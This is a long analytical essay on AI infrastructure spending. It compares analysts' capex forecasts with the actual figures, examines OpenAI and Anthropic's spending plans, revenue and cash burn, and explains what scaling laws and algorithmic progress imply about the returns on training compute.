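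Aschenbrenner's forecast of $8 trillion worldwide in 2030 alone is far higher than analysts' forecasts. Goldman Sachs expects about $7.6 trillion for all of 2026 to 2031, according to Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026). Even if the consensus of $1.2 trillion for 2030 is too low by the same proportion as Alphabet's first estimate was, the five companies would spend about $4.4 trillion that year.

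### Whether the forecasts will be too low again

The last three forecasts were too low by about a third, but adding a third to every new one would be risky. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to keep growing. It did, but they had built too much too soon and borrowed heavily to do it, and their spending fell sharply after 2000. In a boom like that, a forecaster who always predicts a slowdown will be too low every year until spending falls, and then much too high. Three low forecasts in a row are therefore to be expected whether the AI boom has one year left or five.

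The hyperscalers have had a smaller downturn of their own. According to Vanguard, their spending grew by 35% in 2021 and 21% in 2022, then fell by 3% in 2023. A forecast that assumed 2022's growth rate would continue would have put 2023 spending at $193 billion, 25% more than the $154 billion the companies spent. That error would have been nearly as large as the one analysts have since made by forecasting too little spending.

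Goldman Sachs calculated in December 2025 that the hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 for the AI boom to match the peak of the telecoms boom. They are on course to spend more than that.

S&P Global found that large American companies held cash equal to 3.3 times their yearly capital spending in 2021, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak. It concluded in September 2026 that the AI boom did not yet have the kind of financing that had made the dot-com build-out fragile.

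That advantage is shrinking quickly. The usual four companies had $62 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) in the year to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier. In the latest quarter, five companies together spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft covered its spending, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Moody's counts about $2.8 trillion of future obligations that mostly don't appear in the companies' debt, including $1 trillion of data-centre leases that haven't started. In November, Jefferies noted that lenders were demanding higher interest rates and that credit markets could determine when the boom turns.

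In the same month, 52% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months. A cut by one company would not necessarily lower the group's total. Amazon has told investors it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Alphabet also has $924 billion of purchase commitments, which would make a sudden stop difficult. UBS expects some delays and mergers but no collapse. It would reconsider if AI developers' revenue slowed, if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for computing, or if larger investments stopped producing correspondingly better AI.

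A fall in 2027 is therefore unlikely, but an underestimate as large as the last three is also less likely than before. Those came from forecasts of 20% or 34% growth. The latest consensus for the four companies already implies about 42%:

1.04 trillion / 730 billion ≈ 1.42

The companies would have to spend $1.4 trillion in 2027, 92% more than in 2026, for the forecast to be too low by a factor of 1.35 again. That is possible, but spending would have to grow faster than in any of the past three years, and the companies would have less cash to pay for it. The record of past forecasts is much less useful for 2028 and later, because the boom could have ended by then.

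### Whether investment forecasts are inflated

Analysts' early forecasts of capital spending by the large technology companies were too low in 2024 and 2025, and almost certainly in 2026, so they were not inflated. The companies have already paid most of the money. This record is not evidence about announced plans, such as OpenAI's, that no company has yet paid for.

The totals are still a poor measure of AI investment. After adjusting them for what they wrongly include and leave out, Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related investment in 2026 will be $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. By these estimates, the consensus of about $800 billion overstates American AI investment and understates the worldwide total. Aschenbrenner's forecast of $500 billion for 2026 was half the adjusted worldwide figure, so by that measure it was too low rather than about right.

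Sceptics have a better case when they argue that the dollar totals exaggerate how much computing power the companies are getting. Part of the spending growth in 2026 and 2027 comes from higher memory prices and early payment, neither of which makes a model more capable.

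## OpenAI's spending plans and the revenue meant to pay for them

Unlike the hyperscalers, OpenAI isn't listed, and most of the sums attached to it are plans that run years ahead.

| Date | Sum | Period | Who stated it | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $5–7 trillion | None given | An unnamed person | A hope, for chip-making worldwide |
| January 2025 | $500 billion | Four years | OpenAI and its partners | An announced intention to build data centres |
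| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | OpenAI | Contracts and looser agreements for computing |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | Through 2030 | An unnamed person | A spending target |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Through 2030 | An unnamed person | A spending projection |
| September 2026 | $856 billion | 2026–2030 | A company presentation from July | A budget forecast |

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Sam Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about building many more chip factories and the power supply for them. One of the newspaper's sources said this might take $5 trillion to $7 trillion, which was never OpenAI's budget.

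The $500 billion was for Stargate, a data-centre project that OpenAI announced at the White House with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. By November 2025, OpenAI put its commitments to cloud and chip companies at up to $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025).

That total included both firm contracts and much looser agreements. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, but that its arrangement with Nvidia was only a letter of intent. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, added up the deals by supplier and got $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035. That sum includes $350 billion for custom chips, which is his own estimate at $35 billion per gigawatt.

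### Whether OpenAI cut its plans

Reuters' *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030* (2026) relies on one unnamed source for the February target. Some news reports presented it as a cut from $1.4 trillion, but the two sums cover different periods. Spread evenly, five years of the larger plan would cost

$1.4 trillion × 5/8 = $875 billion

Payments probably start small, because OpenAI pays for much of the computing as it comes into use. If they grew by 23% a year, they would total $600 billion over the first five of the eight years even if OpenAI had cut nothing. Its costs have recently grown much faster. The cost of running its models quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

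The two sums may also include different costs. The bank HSBC noted in November 2025 that OpenAI was aiming for 36 GW of computing by the end of the decade. At Tunguz's $35 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $1.26 trillion, so the $1.4 trillion looks like the full price of the capacity. The February target seems to include only what OpenAI will have paid by 2030. OpenAI may still have dropped some projects, but these totals aren't enough to tell whether it did.

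The increase since February is better established, because the later forecasts also run to 2030. OODA Loop (2026) relays a report that attributed the rise to about $750 billion to new agreements with cloud companies. The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation seen by the Financial Times. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) dates that presentation to July, the same month as the $750 billion figure. The two figures may differ partly because the $856 billion covers infrastructure as well as computing power.

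The starting figure is also uncertain. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's internal documents from early 2026 put the cost of training and running its models through 2030 at $665 billion, including nearly $440 billion for training. The forecast rose by 43% in about five months if the starting figure is $600 billion, or by 29% if it is $665 billion.

### What happened to Nvidia's $100 billion

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would install at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems and that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as the data centres opened. Nvidia's shares rose by 4%. Much of the money would have gone back to Nvidia as payment for chips, so this may be another case of double-counting.

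Ten weeks later, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement" with OpenAI (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*). Nvidia had also warned in a regulatory filing that the investment might never happen. Kress added that Nvidia's sales outlook of roughly $500 billion for 2025 and 2026 didn't include the new agreement.

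By February 2026, Nvidia was close to finalising an investment of $30 billion instead, according to Reuters. Set against the announcement, that gives

log₁₀(30 / 100) ≈ −0.52 OOM

That is a much larger error than analysts made in forecasting the hyperscalers' capital spending in any of the past three years, and in the opposite direction. The comparison is not entirely fair, because "up to $100 billion" was a maximum and the $30 billion was a different kind of deal, a share in an ordinary funding round that didn't depend on data centres opening. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, so it found other investors. Still, it would have been wrong to count the $100 billion as AI investment in September 2025.

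### How much of Stargate exists

Journalists toured a Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, in September 2025, but most of the project is still under construction. At another Texas site, Stargate Frontier, building was well underway in October 2026, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. The developer's first permit for gas engines there covered less than half of the electricity the campus needs. The state granted a permit for the full 2.6 GW only after pausing such approvals for two months.

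Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a third site will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. That is more than the 3.7 million given above as the largest plan for that year, and about half what Aschenbrenner forecast for the largest cluster. Oracle owns the chips, so they count towards its capital spending rather than OpenAI's.

The total capacity finished so far is uncertain, but a rough upper limit can be estimated. The largest AI data centre in the world had about 1 GW in November 2026, so Abilene can't have had more. If Abilene is the only finished site and capacity costs $35 billion per gigawatt, then at most about $35 billion of the $500 billion had been spent on working data centres when almost half of the four years had passed. Total spending is higher because the unfinished sites have also cost money.

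Stargate could still succeed after a slow start, since many of its data centres may open at about the same time. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) reports a July assessment that the project faced many risks and had yet to be proven feasible on the promised scale. OpenAI has kept adding to its plans. In August it leased a 10 GW campus from a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). At Tunguz's price, filling that campus would cost another $350 billion.

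### OpenAI's forecasts and results

OpenAI had $13.1 billion of revenue in 2025, 31% more than the $10 billion target that Reuters' source gave. The Decoder compares the revenue with a later forecast, which OpenAI beat by only $100 million. These comparisons can both be right, because by the summer of 2025 OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $13 billion.

The same source said that OpenAI "spent $8 billion" that year. This must mean its cash burn, or spending minus cash coming in, because its total costs were far higher. The company's audited accounts leaked, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarizes them as showing $13.07 billion of revenue, $34 billion of costs and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

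OpenAI's forecasts for later years all come from leaked documents or unnamed people. The last column below adds up the cash OpenAI expected to gain or lose over the five years.

| Forecast from | Revenue in 2026 | Cash burn in 2026 | Net cash, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | $8 billion | +$14 billion |
| Autumn 2025 | – | $17 billion | −$69 billion |
| Early 2026 | $30 billion | $25 billion | −$179 billion |
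| July 2026 | $36 billion | – | −$278 billion |
| December 2026 | – | $45 billion | – |

In less than two years, the forecast of cash burn for 2026 grew by a factor of 5.6, or 0.75 OOM. OpenAI did not overestimate its sales. Its forecast for 2030 revenue rose from about $200 billion in summer 2025 to more than $280 billion in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, and then to $350 billion. Spending plans grew even faster. The July forecast breaks down as follows, using the figures in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*:

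$840 billion revenue − $856 billion computing − $262 billion other costs = −$278 billion

HSBC estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI would be $207 billion short by 2030. HSBC used a slightly different measure, but its estimate was much closer to OpenAI's current forecast than the figures in OpenAI's own documents were at the time. Neither forecast can be checked until 2030, and OpenAI has already lowered its own, which was $305 billion in May.

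CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The $85 billion total is close to the $82 billion it forecast for the two years in early 2026, but OpenAI now expects to burn more of it in the first year. But it also expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, far above the $62 billion it expected at the start of 2026.

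### A $20 billion disagreement about one number

Even OpenAI's current revenue is hard to establish. In late September 2026, news outlets reported that its annualised revenue was about $70 billion. Two weeks later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected this to $50 billion.

The difference comes from how the two companies count sales made through cloud companies. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's revenue the way Anthropic does, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

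This changes the ranking of the two companies. Anthropic's run rate was $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The September figure was 42% higher than OpenAI's $50 billion, but the two companies were almost equal when measured on the same basis.

### Anthropic's growth against its plan

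Anthropic's figures are more trustworthy because they come from the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public in November 2026, and a company is legally liable for what it states in a prospectus. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic had reportedly projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, according to Augment Pulse. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives the results as $11.56 billion and $974 million. Beating a revenue projection by 6% for one quarter is weak evidence about longer forecasts. Anthropic's plans from 2025 are a better test. It expected to burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and to break even in 2028, but it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's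 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Anthropic had its first quarterly operating profit about two years before it expected to break even, but it still made an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the first nine months of the year, as TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reported. Its revenue growth also slowed, from about 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third.

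### The revenue that the spending requires

In June 2024, David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia published an estimate that became known as "AI's $600B question". He expected Nvidia to be selling AI chips at a rate of about $150 billion a year by the end of 2024. He doubled this to cover energy and buildings. Then he doubled it again, because the companies that rent or use the computers need a gross margin of about 50%:

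$150 billion × 2 × 2 = $600 billion

Companies have to earn the $600 billion over the whole working life of one year's chips, rather than in a single year. But if they buy the same amount every year, several years' chips bring in revenue at once, and the industry needs $600 billion a year. Cahn used generous guesses for the big technology companies' AI revenue, and most of the $600 billion was still unaccounted for.

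Goldman Sachs's estimate of $1 trillion for worldwide AI investment in 2026 already includes buildings, so only the second doubling applies, which gives $2 trillion. The equipment must earn that much over its life, or $400 billion a year if it lasts five years. OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, and Anthropic will have about $53 billion if its October pace holds. To reach $400 billion, other companies would have to earn 3.5 times as much from AI as these two leading developers combined.

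The test is a little early, since equipment bought in 2026 will mostly be used in later years. OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2027 and Anthropic's October run rate already add up to $186 billion. But companies will buy more equipment in 2027, and they will need additional revenue to pay for it.

The gap between AI companies' revenue and AI investment has grown in dollars but shrunk as a share of investment. At the end of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion, or 4% of the $150 billion that Aschenbrenner estimated for that year's AI investment. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of $131 billion, or 13% of Goldman Sachs's $1 trillion estimate of AI investment. These percentages are rough because the two investment estimates use different methods, but revenue has clearly grown faster than investment.

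In June 2024, Jim Covello, then the head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, said he expected AI infrastructure to cost about $1 trillion over several years and asked what problem it would solve that was worth that much. He argued that successful technologies such as the internet had replaced expensive methods with cheaper ones from the start, while AI was an expensive way to do work that already cost little.

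Programming is the best answer to him so far. Anthropic's growth came largely from its coding tool, and by September 2026 it had 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of running its models for customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

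Covello's objection looks weaker for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole. OpenAI's comparable margin fell to 33% in 2025, below its target of 46%. Anthropic's 85-cent figure also excludes sales commissions and, more importantly, training and research, which make up at least two-thirds of its computing bill. If a developer must keep paying for larger training runs to keep its customers, those costs should be counted in the price of the service.

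Customers have paid far more for AI than sceptics expected in 2024, but still much less than the investment requires. Whether the investment pays off depends on several more years of fast growth.

### Why growth that comes a year late can ruin a buyer

A developer has to order computing long before it knows how much it will sell. Anthropic linked its revenue in 2026 to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Suppose a company expects its revenue to triple from $40 billion to $120 billion next year and plans to spend 60% of that, $72 billion, on computing. If the growth comes a year late, it will owe $72 billion on revenue of $40 billion. The general rule is

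computing bill / actual revenue = planned share × expected growth factor

Here the company would owe 0.6 × 3, or 180%, of its revenue. A company that expected 20% growth and made the same mistake would owe 72%, which would be painful but survivable. A one-year delay is therefore more dangerous the faster a company expects to grow.

The July presentation makes it possible to estimate the damage at OpenAI. Suppose revenue stayed at $36 billion in 2027 and every later year's revenue also arrived a year late. The $350 billion planned for 2030 would fall outside the period, and a second year at $36 billion would take its place:

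$840 billion − $350 billion + $36 billion = $526 billion

OpenAI would lose $314 billion of revenue by 2030. If its spending didn't change, its cash burn would rise from $278 billion to $592 billion. It could avoid some of that increase, because serving fewer customers costs less and suppliers might agree to delay deliveries. But CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) noted that the money OpenAI raised in March will run out in 2028 even on the original plan. Investors would then have to put in far more money just after growth had disappointed them. In December, Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* reported that OpenAI was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

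Anthropic has taken a similar risk with a larger cash reserve. Its five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than its October revenue run rate. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and has since raised $81 billion from its share sale. Together, these sums could pay for the five deals for about two years without any revenue.

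It is less clear how much of its spending Anthropic could cancel. In reports published within a month of each other, Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) puts its commitments at $441 billion, while TheWrap gives roughly $900 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that such totals differ because some count only fixed obligations and others include spending that may never happen. Reuters reported in September that, of at least $518 billion in commitments, about 80% either could not be canceled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the computers.

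Developers also lose sales if they buy too little computing. Anthropic says its customers want more than it can supply, and Altman has argued that OpenAI is more likely to have too little than too much. But a developer that buys too much can run out of money. The largest spending plans assume that revenue will keep multiplying, so one year of slow growth could make those plans much smaller.

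## What ten times more training compute buys according to scaling laws

In early 2026 OpenAI planned to spend nearly $440 billion on training its models through 2030. Critics of such plans say that more money for training does not buy proportionally more capability. According to scaling laws, this is true if "proportionally" means equal gains for equal sums, because going from $9 billion to $10 billion helps a developer less than going from $1 billion to $2 billion. But scaling laws predict fairly similar gains each time spending is multiplied by the same factor, so going from $10 billion to $100 billion helps roughly as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion, although it costs ten times as much.

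### The experiments and the formula

Scaling laws describe a language model's performance by its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. That loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.3 for 10%. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens.

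Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When neither the size of the model nor the amount of text held it back, the loss followed a simple rule, where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, ten times the training compute cuts the loss by about 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute. The law has no lower limit, but Kaplan and colleagues expected the loss to level off before it reached zero.

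They advised a developer with ten times the budget to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was wrong. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. Many of the earlier models had been too small to show this. They fitted the following formula to their results:

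L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can be certain which word comes next. The fitted value is 1.69.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. The fit gave A = 406.4 and a = 0.34.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training. The fit gave B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

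More compute can reduce only the last two terms, and their sum is the reducible loss.

### From the formula to a tenfold budget

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. On a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% less text. That cuts the size term by about a% and raises the data term by about b%. At the best split the two changes cancel out:

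a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The two terms therefore keep the same ratio at every budget, and both shrink by the same factor. To shrink them by a factor r, N has to grow by r^(1/a) and D by r^(1/b), so compute has to grow by r^(1/a + 1/b). Solving for r gives

reducible loss ∝ C^−(ab / (a + b))

With the published exponents, ab / (a + b) is about 0.154:

ten times the compute: 10^−0.154 ≈ 0.70, a cut of 30%

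compute needed to halve the reducible loss: 2^(1/0.154) ≈ 90 times

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using 240 of the data points, which they recovered from the colours on a published chart. They got exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, and an E of 1.82. The new exponents raise the combined exponent to 0.178, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute.

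The refit is more trustworthy than the original fit. One of the original lead authors confirmed that their fitting software stopped before reaching the best values. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that error margins as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published formula also contradicted the paper's own advice, since it implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other methods and the refit give about 20.

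The next table shows what both versions imply for a developer whose training run now costs $100 million, if methods and the price of computing stay the same. The reducible loss starts at 100.

| Cost of the training run | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100 | 100 |
| $1 billion | 70 | 66 |
| $10 billion | 49 | 44 |
| $100 billion | 35 | 29 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss. On the published fit, the first increase costs an extra $900 million and removes 30 percentage points of the starting reducible loss, while the last costs an extra $90 billion and removes 15. A dollar spent on the last increase therefore reduces the loss by about one two-hundredth as much as a dollar spent on the first.

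The exponent differs between studies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured 0.093 using different text and a different way of dividing it into tokens. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by only 19%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. The models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so I'd give this figure less weight for large models. The form of the equation is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) presents a different formula that has about a third of the error on one dataset when predicting models larger than those it was fitted to, but is hardly any better on the most distant predictions.

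Developers also depart from the best split on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, and that many developers train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run. On the refit, a model a quarter of the ideal size trained on four times the text has 12% more reducible loss. Cutting the training budget by nearly half would have the same effect, but the smaller model's answers each cost about a quarter as much. A company with many customers may accept that trade, in which case the model's loss will understate what the company got for its money.

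### Why loss is not capability

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had used the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The refit estimates a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a difference of just over 1%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects.

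A tiny change in loss can come with a large change in test scores. One reason is that loss is an average over all text, much of which is either easy or impossible to predict. The few tokens that show whether a model can solve a problem hardly affect the average.

A model with a lower loss isn't necessarily better at every task. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 collections of text that the researchers compared, including one of mathematics problems, but it scored lower than Gopher in four MMLU subjects. In college mathematics, it scored 32% and Gopher 37%. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, an investor can't use a scaling law to predict which abilities the next tenfold increase in compute will bring.

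### Ord's argument that the returns are poor

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that people have misread these laws as good news. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so under Kaplan's rule the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it needed grew that fast. Charts of scaling laws make this growth hard to see because their logarithmic axes turn a steep curve into a gentle straight line.

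He makes the same point with real models. GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 clearly better than GPT-3, but each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. In most fields, people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

Ord is right that reducing a model's error takes disproportionately more compute, but he overstates how much. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times the compute. That holds for Kaplan's rule, which treats the whole loss as error. In Hoffmann's formula, most of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text. On the refit, this unpredictability makes up 92% of Chinchilla's loss, so no amount of compute could halve the total. Halving the reducible part takes 50 to 90 times the compute. The compute needed therefore still rises very steeply, but with roughly the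 6th power of the factor by which error falls rather than the 20th.

Ord also thinks Hoffmann's results make matters worse, because their curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line. A minimum loss above zero would produce a bend like that even if the loss above that minimum kept falling at the same rate.

Measures of useful work can show the same pattern. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projects the share of AI-written programs that pass their tests. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the share from about 65% to 75%. A budget of $1 billion would lift it to only about 80%, and $1 trillion to 90%. But actual pass rates had already beaten those figures, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

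Since 2020, the known power laws have predicted diminishing returns in Ord's sense, so these are not a sign that scaling has stopped working. News reports often use "diminishing returns" to mean that a new model fell short of expectations, while *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* uses the term for results worse than the power laws predict.

Ord writes that financial returns could rise much faster than accuracy, because a good enough system might replace a large share of human labour. So he doesn't conclude that the investment is foolish.

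### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a reason why they might. Suppose a task consists of many steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is p^t. The number of steps H that the model completes with a success rate s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

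At a 50% success rate this gives

99% accuracy per step: ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69 steps

99.9% accuracy per step: ln(0.5) / ln(0.999) ≈ 693 steps

The model's score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point, but the model could complete tasks ten times as long. If customers pay for long tasks, the improvement is worth much more than the change in score suggests.

Scaling laws alone don't imply that ten times the compute would let a model complete tasks ten times as long. When accuracy is high, the length of task a model can complete is nearly inversely proportional to its error rate per step. If that error rate fell in line with the reducible loss, ten times the compute would cut it by 30% to 34% and make tasks 1.4 to 1.5 times as long. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would then take between 400,000 and 3 million times the compute. However, errors may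 not follow the loss so closely.

Sinha and colleagues assume that steps are independent and that models never correct themselves, and their own experiments show that accuracy isn't constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, but even the best model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

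Accuracy fell partly because the conversations grew long and partly because they contained the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted more wrong totals into the history, the models made more mistakes later. Making the models larger did not fix this, but training them to reason before answering did. Some of the growth in task length therefore comes from a change of method, which no law relating loss to training compute would have predicted.

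Ord uses much the same mathematics as Sinha's team. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises work in which he attributes AI agents' failures at long tasks to a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. They disagree more about what to emphasise than about the formula.

Test results suggest a larger effect than 1.5 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points on average. The best models gained 0.55 points a year from all causes, so a tenfold increase in compute matched about eight months of progress. Each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the score, which is the weaker sense of "proportional".

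Ho and colleagues also fitted a conversion from their score to METR's task lengths. By this conversion, a model trained with ten times the compute can complete tasks about 4 times as long (3 to 5.5 times, depending on the Llama family used). This may overstate the effect of compute, because the models used to fit the conversion had also improved in other ways, including being trained to reason.

For revenue to keep pace with training costs, customers would have to pay ten times as much for a model that handles tasks 1.5 to 4 times as long. They might do so if the model could then work without supervision, but probably not if someone still had to check every result.

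### Getting more from the same compute

Everything so far leaves out algorithmic progress, which can come from better text as well as better methods. Chinchilla is a simple example. On the refit, a model of the right size could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. The estimates of how fast this happens range from 2 to 60 times a year:

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to a tenfold saving |
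|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated over 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 37 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss of published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores | 6 times (range 1–50) | 15 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | 7–10 months |

The last column shows how long a developer would have to wait to match a training run with ten times the compute instead of paying for one. The wait is three years on the lowest estimate and about seven months on the highest.

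The usual starting point for estimating algorithmic progress is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 analysis of hundreds of models. It replaces N and D in Hoffmann's formula with "effective" quantities that grow by a fixed percentage each year. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every eight months, and that it fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The first figure works out to a factor of 2.8 a year and the second, over 11 years, to 2.5. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Amodei guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4 a year, and a separate study of falling prices for open models gave about 3.

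That agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because models got better methods and more compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate by fitting data on past models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's assessment of the evidence, reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions changes some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much worse the models became. All the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate savings. But the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew from 8 to 29 times as they required better performance. Extending that trend to the amounts of training compute used in 2023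 gives a total saving of 3,360 times, though this is a long extrapolation from tiny models.

If they are right, much of what people call algorithmic progress needs large budgets to have any effect. The rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. For example, if each in a series of ever larger modern Transformers uses a technique that saves a constant factor of two over a plain Transformer, their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to the LSTM but doesn't grow at all relative to the plain Transformer.

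The Transformer seems to be an exception to Ord's view that better algorithms only lower the cost by a constant factor and leave the steepness of the curve unchanged, since it improved the exponent. The later changes to the Transformer that Gundlach's team tested did not improve the exponent.

The higher estimates use test scores rather than loss. They rise when extra compute explains less of the improvement, because better methods must then account for the rest. The Llama 3.1 family gained less from extra compute than the older families, so using it alone gives an estimate of 20 times a year, compared with 4 or 5 for the others. Each family has only four models, and Ho's team could not explain the difference.

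MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets still higher figures from models that were the most efficient for their training compute when they came out. Its figures include improvements made after the initial training on text. Newer models may also score well because their developers tuned them to the tests, or because they use more computing for each answer. The result mainly shows how little training compute a follower needs to match last year's models, so applying a factor of 60 a year to forecasts for the leaders would be a mistake.

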